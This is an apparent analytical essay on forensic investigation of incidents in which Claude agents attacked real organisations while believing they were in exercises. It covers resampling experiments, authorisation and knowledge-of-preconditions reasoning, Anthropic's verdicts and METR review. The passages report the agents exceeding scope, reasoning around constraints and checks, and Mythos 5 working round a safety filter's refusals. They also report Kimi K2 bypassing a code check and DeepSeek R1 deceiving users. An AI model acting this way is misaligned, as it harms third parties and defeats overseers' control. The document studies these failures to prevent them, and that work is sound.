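Anthropic resampled the transcripts of three of the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations. For Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public registry while writing that the internet was simulated, the researchers chose action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the output just before each of these points, or inserted a new one, to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, for example with genuine or fake certificate details. Then they let the model continue for five turns.

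At action 67, evidence that its target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. At action 58, the model acted outside the exercise in 74 to 89 percent of runs, depending on the version, and Anthropic found no significant effect of the edits. In one run the model wrote that it might be looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

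The model's behavior did change after one further edit, in which the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic reads the first result as a sign that awareness of possible harm was not enough to stop the model. That seems right, but the model's belief about the internet may still have mattered, because "might be real" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. When the researchers added a question at the end of the rerun, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in 17 percent of answers after evidence of reality, 10 percent with no edit and 3 percent after evidence of simulation, with both points pooled. The error bars on the first two figures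 overlap. So the certificates may have moved the model from near certainty that it was in a simulation to mild doubt, and the blunt statement may then have convinced it that the internet was real. On this reading the model did rely on its belief, but it needed far too much evidence before it would stop.

Testing progressively stronger versions of the edit could settle this. If the attack rate falls gradually, the model is weighing the probability. If the rate stays at 45 percent until the version with the outright statement and then drops to zero, that would suggest the model responds to being told and hardly at all to its own inferences.

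### Permission and Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 already thought the company it attacked was real, so more evidence of that should have made little difference. It lacked permission for the attack. Anthropic tried changing both the evidence that the company was real and the information about permission.

| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any engagement with the real site |
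|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the site denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model behaved as its answers to questions had suggested. It continued when it learned more about how real the company was, and mostly stopped when it learned that nobody had authorised the attack. In reruns of key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time.

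The notice and the operator's message are orders as well as information. A model that had never cared whether it was authorised might still obey a direct prohibition. A purely factual edit would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the order. For example, the edit could add a document listing the companies that had agreed to take part, with this company missing from the list.

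#### How much 48 runs can show

The percentages in the table all fit 48 runs per version, or a multiple of 48. That number is an inference from the decimals: 2.1 percent is 1 in 48, and 47.9 percent is 23 in 48. On that assumption, the model engaged with the site in 33 unedited runs and in 11 runs with the notice. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of runs in each version, the 95 percent interval for the difference is approximately

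$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $p_1 = 33/48$ and $p_2 = 11/48$, the difference is 46 percentage points, with an interval from about 28 to 64. The notice had a large effect, although its exact size is uncertain.

The result for the registration record needs more careful interpretation. The difference is 33 runs against 32, or 2 points, but the interval extends from a reduction of 21 points to an increase of 17. An edit that stopped the model in one run out of six could easily have produced this result. Seeing no engagement in 48 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. In the worst case, 48 runs per version measure a difference to within 20 points, and narrowing that to 10 points takes about 190 runs per version.

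These intervals assume that the runs are independent, which is reasonable if they all start from one point and the investigator only wants to know about that point. A claim about how the model behaved during the whole attack needs runs from several points, and runs from the same point tend to turn out alike because they share everything that came before it. If the 48 runs came from four points, 12 from each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs from the same point, they would be equivalent to about 11 independent runs by the formula given earlier for repeated answers. The interval for the notice would then widen to between 9 and 83 points. If both versions used the same four points, comparing them point by point would recover some of that precision.

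Such correlations can be much higher than 0.3. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions short and had a second model continue them, playing the user and inventing the tool results. A judge then scored how realistic 90 of these continuations looked. The 90 came from only ten sessions, and differences between sessions accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the scores. If that share is treated as the correlation, the 90 scores carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo therefore calculated their interval from one value per session. An agent's actions may vary more from run to run than these realism scores did, but an investigator who reports 90 runs should still say how many starting points they came from.

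### The research model's lucky stop

Anthropic's internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name, apparently correcting a false belief. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs.

The rate of stopping fell to zero when a further edit replaced the real company with a fictitious one. The researchers also tried *prefilling*, which means writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it.

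| Edit | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral opening to the reasoning | 14% |
| Opening that asserts a simulation | 0% |
| Opening that asserts the company is real | 100% |

The neutral opening is the fair baseline for the last two rows, because interrupting the model's reasoning may itself have raised the rate somewhat. Even against that baseline, the effect is very large. But unlike an edited tool result, a prefill only shows what the model does once it has written a conclusion. It doesn't show whether the evidence would have led the model to that conclusion, and here it usually did not.

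Even with a low stopping rate, the model might have ended the attack before long. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90 percent chance within 400. But if a model that has continued once is likely to continue again, it could go on more or less indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

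The researchers also reran the long deliberation in which the model had decided it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake was typical. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it understood the evidence and never tried to attack. It then always began searching for another target that might be simulated.

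That search suggests that correcting the belief solves only part of the problem, because the model still had an impossible task. Another edit left the evidence about the internet unchanged and only added an instruction offering a command to end the run, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model used the command in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. From the point where it was deliberating about the internet, it used the command within ten turns in 40 percent of runs.

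### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic also tested how long a correct instruction keeps its effect. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
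| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a *momentum effect* and suspects that it also biased how the model read new evidence. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents. For an investigator, this means a complete instruction can be in the context, only three turns old, and still fail to guide the action more than half the time.

The table probably exaggerates how quickly a reminder loses its effect in a live run. The turns between the reminder and the action appear to be the recorded ones, which Mythos 5 produced without seeing a reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows an agent that read the rule and then broke it three times in a row. A model continuing that transcript may treat the rule as not applying, or may just continue the pattern. In a live run, Mythos 5 would usually have stopped at the first turn, so the later situation would seldom have arisen.

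The distance between the reminder and the action might alone explain part of the fading. To test this, the investigator could separate them with three turns of harmless work, such as reading documentation. If 90 percent of runs still stop, the model's own rule-breaking causes the fading, but if only 40 percent do, any intervening text is enough to cause it.

### What the rerun itself can distort

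The first step after an edit needs no invented material, since the model responds to saved text. After that, the model may send a command that the original agent never sent, so there is no saved result to return. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the missing results. This is a problem when studying whether a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, because they are simulated from the second step on. A slightly implausible reply from an invented server gives the model a good reason to believe it is in a simulation, which it wrongly believed in the incident.

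Lim and Neo's findings suggest that invented results can be convincing when they follow a real transcript. Their judge compared each continuation with a separate real session and picked the continuation as more realistic 42 percent of the time. It picked the untouched source sessions 43 percent of the time, and scenarios the second model had made up from scratch 29 percent of the time. In 900 continuations, no agent said it was being tested, but five raised the possibility. One of those noticed that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". However, the continuations lasted at most three exchanges and dealt with ordinary coding. A language model would find it much harder to imitate email providers, payment pages and security scanners for hundreds of steps.

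Reruns also keep the model's earlier behaviour. Anthropic did not resample whole runs, so a model that attacks in a rerun may do so partly because the transcript already shows it attacking. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, found that DeepSeek R1 deceived users in one test environment because it was staying consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it. The other models they studied did not do this. Starting the rerun from an earlier point reduces the problem but leaves more of the run to simulate.

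Grading errors can also distort the comparison. If a grader recognises 90 percent of the runs in which the agent attacked and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, any true difference between two versions shrinks to 80 percent of its size, so a measured gap of 46 points would mean a real one of about 57. As long as the error rates are the same in both versions, they make an effect look smaller but don't create a false one. But an edit can change the error rates. Evidence that the situation is real changes what the agent writes, and a grader that reads the reasoning may judge the same command more harshly after "this could be a real company" than after "this is a simulation". Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake with Mythos 5's original transcript. Removing the reasoning and grading only the commands and their results avoids this problem.

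Lim and Neo's judges read the whole transcript for context but count only what the agent did after the cut. This practice is worth copying because otherwise a harmful act before the cut could count against every rerun, whatever the edit. The judges also flag close calls, which is worth copying too.

### Newer models in the same situations

A developer can also resample an old transcript with a different model to see whether the problem has been fixed. Anthropic did this for the three incidents with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table shows how often each model stopped or chose not to go ahead. Most values come from a chart and are approximate.

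| Point in the transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to neighbouring computers | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Research model recognises a real company (up to ten actions) | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models mostly do better, except for Opus 5 on the research model's transcript, but the comparison is biased in their favor. An incident transcript exists because its model went ahead at these points, so that model is likely to go ahead again. Other models, old or new, were not selected this way. Several older models also stopped more often than Mythos 5 did on Mythos 5's transcript. A fairer test would include transcripts in which the newer models themselves did harm.

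A full simulation avoids this by letting each model act from the beginning. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, described earlier, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs, even though it had backed away in every replay of Mythos 5's decision point. The two results can both be right because the replay tests one decision and a long run contains many. A model with a 2 percent chance of going ahead at each decision has about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 decisions.

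The newer models had lower rates in the simulation for two reasons. They concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did conclude it, they were less likely to do serious harm. Only the first is an improvement in what the models believed. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 percent.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the only way to find the flag was to break into a simulated copy of the company's site. None of the eight production models did so in any variant. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked in 38 percent of runs. It faced the same scenario as the others, so the difference comes from training, not missing information.

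Another set of reruns looked at what happens when a safeguard intervenes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter that can refuse a command and give the model a reason, which is also information about what the model may do. Anthropic estimates that the filter would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the research model's. In a limited number of reruns that continued from a refusal, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way.

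### Model forensics

Aditya and Gerson call this kind of investigation *model forensics*, which means finding out why a model did something worrying, and in particular whether it was confused or knew what it was doing. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same line of research, describes a protocol in which the investigator reads the chain of thought for possible explanations, then tests them by editing the prompt or the environment. Because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasons, the investigator accepts an explanation only when several different experiments support it.

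One of its six case studies concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its change, but existing errors in the library blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. It might have misunderstood what the user wanted or been avoiding the work. The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the task as somebody else's problem, it never advised against fixing the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood.

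*Model Incrimination* could not settle whether the model thought it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers looked for attempts to hide the shortcut and found none. They treat this as limited evidence, because a model might leave a shortcut unhidden if it sees nothing wrong with it, suspects a test, or does not realize it could hide it.

Aditya and Gerson's study of another model, Kimi K2.5, shows that changing one fact at a time can miss some of what influences a model's behavior. The model had to improve an email to investors, and found a legal review showing that the company's main customer used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. It added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. That rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the review's worrying content with something mundane, and to 35 percent when they removed only the ethical material. No other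 single edit had more than about a third of the effect of removing the ethical material. They had to remove several factors together to bring the rate near zero, to about 3 percent. Moving the customer from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent when other factors were already gone.

The shop's agent could behave in the same way. The engineer's request and the label "orders-test" both gave it reason to think it was on the test copy. Suppose it deletes the tables in 90 percent of runs with both, in 88 percent without the label, in 87 percent with a neutral request, and in 20 percent with neither. Each source of the false belief looks irrelevant when tested separately. An investigator who finds that no single edit matters should try removing the most likely sources in pairs.

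### Replaying a vehicle's log

Engineers who work on self-driving cars use a version of this test called *log replay*. They feed recorded sensor data from a real drive into changed software and see what it would have done. Uber did this with its revised software after the crash in Tempe.

As with Schiaparelli's logged readings, the recording is reliable only until the new software first does something the original didn't. Suppose the original car kept going at 20 m/s and the new software brakes at 5 m/s². After one second the replayed car is 2.5 m behind its recorded position, and after two seconds it is 10 m behind, but the recorded camera images still show the road from the original car's position.

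Other road users are a bigger problem, because in a plain replay they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If another vehicle was following 15 m behind at the same speed, its recorded track runs into the braking car after about 2.4 seconds. The replay shows a rear-end collision that probably would not have happened, because a real driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down. A replay can also miss a collision. A pedestrian in the log keeps walking at the same pace and clears the lane just in time, when in reality she might have stopped in surprise at the braking car.

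Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. This removes the absurd collisions, but the result then depends on assumptions about how people behave, much as a long rerun of a language-model agent depends on invented tool results. Engineers can tell from the log whether Uber's new software would have started braking four seconds before the impact, because nothing had changed until then. To claim that the car would have missed the woman, they also have to make assumptions about what she would have done when she saw it slow down.

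## Deciding whether missing information caused the failure

Reruns can show that an agent would have acted differently with different information. The investigator still has to decide what kind of gap there was, whether it caused the failure, and whether the agent should have acted at all on the information it had.

### A procedure for classifying the gap

The procedure examines one fact at a time, because a system can be right about one and wrong about another. Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked was real but wrongly believed it had permission. For the online shop's agent, the fact to examine is which database it was connected to.

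1. Establish the real state at the moment of the action, using evidence from outside the system.
2. Establish what the system believed. If it believed the truth, there is no gap about this fact. The system recognised the situation and disregarded it, and the explanation lies in its goals or its decision rule. If the evidence doesn't settle what it believed, keep both possibilities open.
3. Search the complete input for anything that bears on the fact. A wrong statement is false information if it was never true and out of date if it once was. A correct statement that made no difference was available but unused.
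4. List the checks that were open to the system and work out what each would have returned. If one would have revealed the real state, the information was obtainable but not sought. If none would have, and nothing in the input revealed it either, the information was absent.
5. Correct the belief and rerun the decision. If the system still acts the same way, the gap existed but did not cause the failure.

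Steps 3 and 4 can both produce a finding, as they do for the shop's agent.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent | The complete input, and a trial showing that every permitted check gives the same result in both situations | Add a sensor or a distinguishing signal, or forbid the action |
| Obtainable but not sought | A specific check that the system had the access and time to make, and the answer it would have returned | Require the check before the action |
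| False | The statement, its source, and the real state when somebody wrote it | Correct the source and stop relying on it alone |
| Out of date | When the fact changed, when the system's source changed, and when the system read it | Update the source faster, or read it again just before acting |
| Available but unused | The exact input, and reruns in which changing the information leaves the action unchanged | Make the information more prominent, retrain the system, or have the tool enforce the condition |
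| Recognised but disregarded | Signs of a correct belief before the action, and reruns in which stating the fact outright changes nothing | Change the training or the decision rule, and block the action from outside |

Misclassifying the failure leads to a useless repair. If both databases answer every query the same way, telling the agent to check first will achieve nothing. If the agent already had the newest order's date in its context and ignored it, repeating the date may not help either.

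"Information absent" is the hardest finding to support, because the investigator must show that no check would have worked. They can test this by running each permitted query on both databases and comparing the answers.

### Knowing that a precondition holds

An agent that could not have known a fact may still have been wrong to act. Yoram Moses, one of the authors of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, set out the reason in 2015 as the *knowledge of preconditions principle*. If an agent may perform an action only when some fact holds, then an agent that always keeps to this rule must know the fact whenever it performs the action. In symbols, with $K_a\varphi$ for "agent $a$ knows $\varphi$",

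$$\text{if } a \text{ performs } \alpha \text{ only where } \varphi \text{ holds, then } a \text{ performs } \alpha \text{ only where } K_a\varphi \text{ holds}$$

The proof uses the definition of knowledge given at the start. Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may delete tables only on the test copy, and the agent deletes them without knowing that it is on the test copy. Then in another possible situation, the agent has exactly the same information but is connected to production. Because the agent's behaviour can depend only on its information, it is just as likely to delete the tables there, which would break the rule.

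The rule "delete only on the test copy" therefore implies a stricter one, "delete only if you know that this is the test copy". A developer who writes the first rule has to give the agent some way of knowing which database it is using. If no check can distinguish the two databases, the agent can follow the rule only by never deleting anything.

An agent may have had no way to check a fact and still have been wrong to act without knowing it, if the rule governing the action required that knowledge. Opus 4.7 found no statement that the real company had agreed to take part. Anthropic notes that the models worked without any human messages during these runs, so Opus 4.7 may have had nobody to ask. If breaking into a real company's systems requires permission, being unable to confirm that permission was a reason to leave the company alone. The people who wrote the prompt were also at fault, because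 they expected the model to stay within a scope they had not told it.

An agent usually can't meet this principle if it is applied strictly. Even an order placed 40 seconds ago might come from a script that feeds made-up orders to the test copy. People accept some risk of being wrong for most actions, so the investigator has to judge whether the agent took a reasonable risk.

### What a check is worth

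Suppose the shop's agent is 95 percent sure that it is connected to the test copy. Deleting the tables has a value of 1 if the agent is right and −100 if it is wrong. Running a check that is always correct reduces the value by 0.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 | −4.05 |
| Check, then delete only on the test copy | 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.85 |
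| Leave the tables alone | | 0 |

Deleting the tables without checking is the worst choice, even though the agent would be right 19 times out of 20. The agent's uncertainty does not excuse the deletion, because that uncertainty made the check worthwhile. If the agent had no way to check, leaving the tables alone would still be better than deleting them.

If $p$ is the probability that the database is the test copy, deleting at once is worth $p - 100(1-p)$ and checking first is worth $p - 0.1$. Checking is the best choice when $p is between 10 and 99.9 percent. Even an imperfect check can be worthwhile. If it mistakes a share $e$ of production databases for the test copy, then at $p = 0.95$ checking first is worth $0.85 - 5e$, which is positive as long as $e$ is below 17 percent.

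Waiting can also do harm. Suppose the disk is nearly full, no check is possible, and leaving the tables alone will stop the shop, an outcome valued at −10. Deleting them, at −4.05, is then the better choice. If the agent then deletes the live orders, the result is terrible but the decision was defensible. A car that can't find out whether the road ahead is slippery is in this position more often than a software agent is.

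An agent may also skip the check because it is too confident. If it is 99.95 percent confident, deleting at once is worth 0.95 and checking first is worth 0.90, so skipping the check is consistent with its beliefs. The investigator then has to find out whether the agent's information justified that much confidence.

### Guarding against hindsight

An investigator already knows the outcome, which makes it look more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that one outcome was the true one rated it more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

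In the database case, an investigator who knows that the agent deleted live orders will notice every sign in the transcript that the agent was working in production. Many of the same signs may appear whenever the agent uses the test copy, but nobody has a reason to look for them there.

One safeguard is to end the transcript just before the decision, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and mix it with transcripts from runs that ended well. Reviewers then judge which database the agent was using in each. If they answer "production" for 80 percent of the failed runs and 75 percent of the harmless ones, the signs available to the agent were nearly useless. If the figures are 80 and 10 percent, the agent had good evidence and should have used it.

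The investigator should also estimate the probabilities from earlier records. If 190 of the last 200 connections labeled "test" led to a test copy, then 95 percent confidence in the label was reasonable, even though the label was wrong this time.

How much the bias matters depends on the stakes. With a loss of 100, the agent should have checked if it was anywhere from 10 to 99.9 percent sure, so an investigator who wrongly thinks it should have been only 70 percent sure still correctly concludes that it should have checked. With a loss of 1, checking is better than deleting immediately only if the agent is less than 90 percent sure. An agent that was 95 percent sure would then have been right to delete, but the investigator, still assuming 70 percent, would wrongly blame it for not checking.

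In its July report on the Claude incidents, Anthropic wrote that a human player would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to, that this was no longer just an exercise. That may be true, but the people making that judgement already knew that the internet was real. A test would be to show security specialists who had not heard of the incident the transcript up to just before the model published its package, and ask them whether it was still an exercise.

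### Anthropic's two verdicts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure occurs when a model's own goals or ways of reasoning lead it to do something its developers do not want. Anthropic pointed out that the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, that a configuration error had given them access anyway, and that attacking an outside system was the assigned task. It saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after recognising that its target was real.

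On 9 September, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could lead to harm. By then the reruns had shown that the research model usually did not stop, which removed one of the July report's reasons for optimism.

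The operational reading still has considerable support. All four prompts contained the same false statement, none defined the scope, and two of the models had lost their targets. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its run. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been closed off as intended, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a closed network would have contained a reckless model just as well as a mistaken one.

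The September reading is stronger for Mythos 5. The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and in the reruns only an outright statement made it give up its original plan. It also reasoned similarly when nobody had misinformed it. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. A classifier flagged 3.4 percent of episodes early in training and 2.0 percent late. In 42 percent of the flagged episodes the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing, and in only 0.5 percent that the situation was not real. The habit seems broader than mistaking real situations for simulations, although these cases were much milder and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the incident.

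Mythos 5 also acted outside the exercise in the UK institute's tests, where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute has since stopped giving agents internet access by default.

Applying the procedure to each incident gives different results, so a single verdict for all four would be misleading.

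| Model | Fact at issue | Finding | Effect of correcting the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was real | False information; obtainable but not sought; available but unused, or possibly disregarded | Gave up its original route only when told outright |
| Internal research model | Its targets were real outside systems | False information; contrary evidence available but misread | Left real targets alone when the evidence was unambiguous, then looked for others |
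| Opus 4.7 | Nobody had authorised the attack | Permission assumed; unclear whether any check was open | Mostly stopped after a notice denying access, and always after a direct prohibition |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The computers belonged to outsiders | False information; possible doubts not pursued | Not tested |

The false sentence explains how Mythos 5's mistaken belief began, but it does not explain well why the belief lasted for more than 1,300 actions. Better information would have prevented the attack only if somebody had put it in terms the model could not explain away. For Opus 4.7, a short list of permitted targets might well have been enough. For the early Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic did not rerun, the operational reading is the most plausible. But that model never questioned in its reasoning whether it was authorised, and when Anthropic asked, it always said it was.

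Anthropic considers the incidents serious but does not think they represent a new kind of misalignment. It found that the models kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Its revised verdict is somewhat more credible than its first because it is less comfortable for the company, but it is still the developer's assessment of its own models. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

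### Outside investigators

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the hacking incidents by early November 2026. On 5 November it published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this is separate from METR's investigation of the incidents.

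The November report illustrates a limit of outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. If the same thing happens with the incident report, it will be hard for anyone who hasn't seen the missing evidence to settle the dispute over what Mythos 5 believed.

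After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them thoroughly. In May 2026, it had already used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

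An investigation of this kind would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. For this, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, developers would also retrain models with parts of the data removed.

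Access to the agent's training matters most when the last step of the procedure shows that a knowledge gap did not cause the failure. If an agent attacks a system it knows to be real, no transcript of the incident can show how it became willing to do so. Access to the model also matters, because investigators can test whether it does the same in similar situations.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could allow the basic facts to be published sooner. Anthropic's July report would have been more reliable if it had covered only those facts and left the question of what the models believed to a fuller investigation. The configuration error, the affected organisations and the sequence of events were largely clear within a week, but Anthropic had not yet run the experiments needed to test its claim about the models' beliefs.

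### Finding the decisive error automatically

People may want to automate this whole task when transcripts are long. Zhang and co-authors (2025) created a test of such automation called Who&When, a set of 184 agent transcripts in which people marked the step where things went wrong. They tried three methods. In the *all-at-once* method, a language model reads the whole transcript and names the step. In the *step-by-step* method, it reads the transcript in order and judges each step based on everything before it. In the *binary search* method, it repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining transcript contains the error.

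Bi and colleagues ran the all-at-once and step-by-step methods again in 2026 and compared them with AgentScope, their own diagnostic tool. AgentScope turns the transcript into a structured graph of steps, checks it separately for each of ten types of failure, and chooses the error that best explains the bad result. Bi and colleagues also built a second test set, AgentErrata, by inserting errors into 303 successful transcripts so that the task failed. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right step, as a range across three language models. None of the methods was given the correct solution.

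| Method | Who&When, runs of automatically generated agent systems | Who&When, runs of hand-built agent systems | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17–27% | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Step by step | 15–34% | 16–24% | 1–18% |
| AgentScope | 25–37% | 22–26% | 30–35% |

Even the best method missed the marked step in more than 60 percent of transcripts. AgentScope's clearest advantage is on AgentErrata, but that test favored it somewhat because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for. Real failures may not fit those types as well.

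The scores improve if a near miss counts. With GPT-5.1, the all-at-once method chose a step within three of the marked step in 79 percent of the transcripts from automatically generated systems. But these transcripts are generally short, and in a ten-step run, always answering "step 5" would be within three steps of the marked step in seven of its ten possible positions.

Part of the disagreement is about what "the decisive error" means. Zhang and co-authors generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect on the result. Bi and colleagues found that many of AgentScope's apparent errors with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of events. In the database case, one method could choose the moment the agent trusted the label, and another could choose the moment it deleted the tables without a query. Both answers would be useful. Before running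 the software, an investigator should decide which kind of error to look for.

Giving AgentScope the correct solution to the agent's task did not help it locate the agent's error on AgentErrata. With GPT-5.1, it found the step where the agent went wrong in 31.4 percent of transcripts without the solution and 29.7 percent with it, a difference of five transcripts. Knowing what the agent should have produced apparently does little to help locate the error.

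#### Distinguishing missing from overlooked information

AgentScope also classifies failures into ten types, including insufficient context, where information was missing, and context miss, where it was overlooked. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the tool chose the right type out of all ten in 44 to 46 percent of AgentErrata transcripts, compared with 18 to 21 percent for a single language model given the list of types and the whole transcript.

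These figures come from lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if any of the types listed is right. The ten types are about equally common in AgentErrata, so listing three at random would score about 30 percent. The software can also identify the type without finding the step. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope got the type right in 46 percent of transcripts and the step in 31 percent. If the two were independent, it would get both right in only about 14 percent.

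The types are also too coarse for an investigator. "Insufficient context" covers both facts the agent could not have obtained and facts a single query would have revealed, although the remedies differ. More fundamentally, software that reads only the transcript has no independent evidence of the real state. A false statement such as "You do not have internet access" can look correct until somebody checks the network.

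Long transcripts are another obstacle. In a timing test by Bi and colleagues, AgentScope took about 25 seconds for a transcript of four steps and 750 seconds for one of 120. Mythos 5's run had about 1,880 actions. At the same time per step, the analysis would take more than three hours, and the check for repeated steps slows down disproportionately as a transcript grows. A few hours is acceptable for a serious incident, but the accuracy figures come from much shorter runs. For now, such software is most useful for suggesting steps to examine. The investigator can then test each one by changing the information at that step and rerunning the decision.
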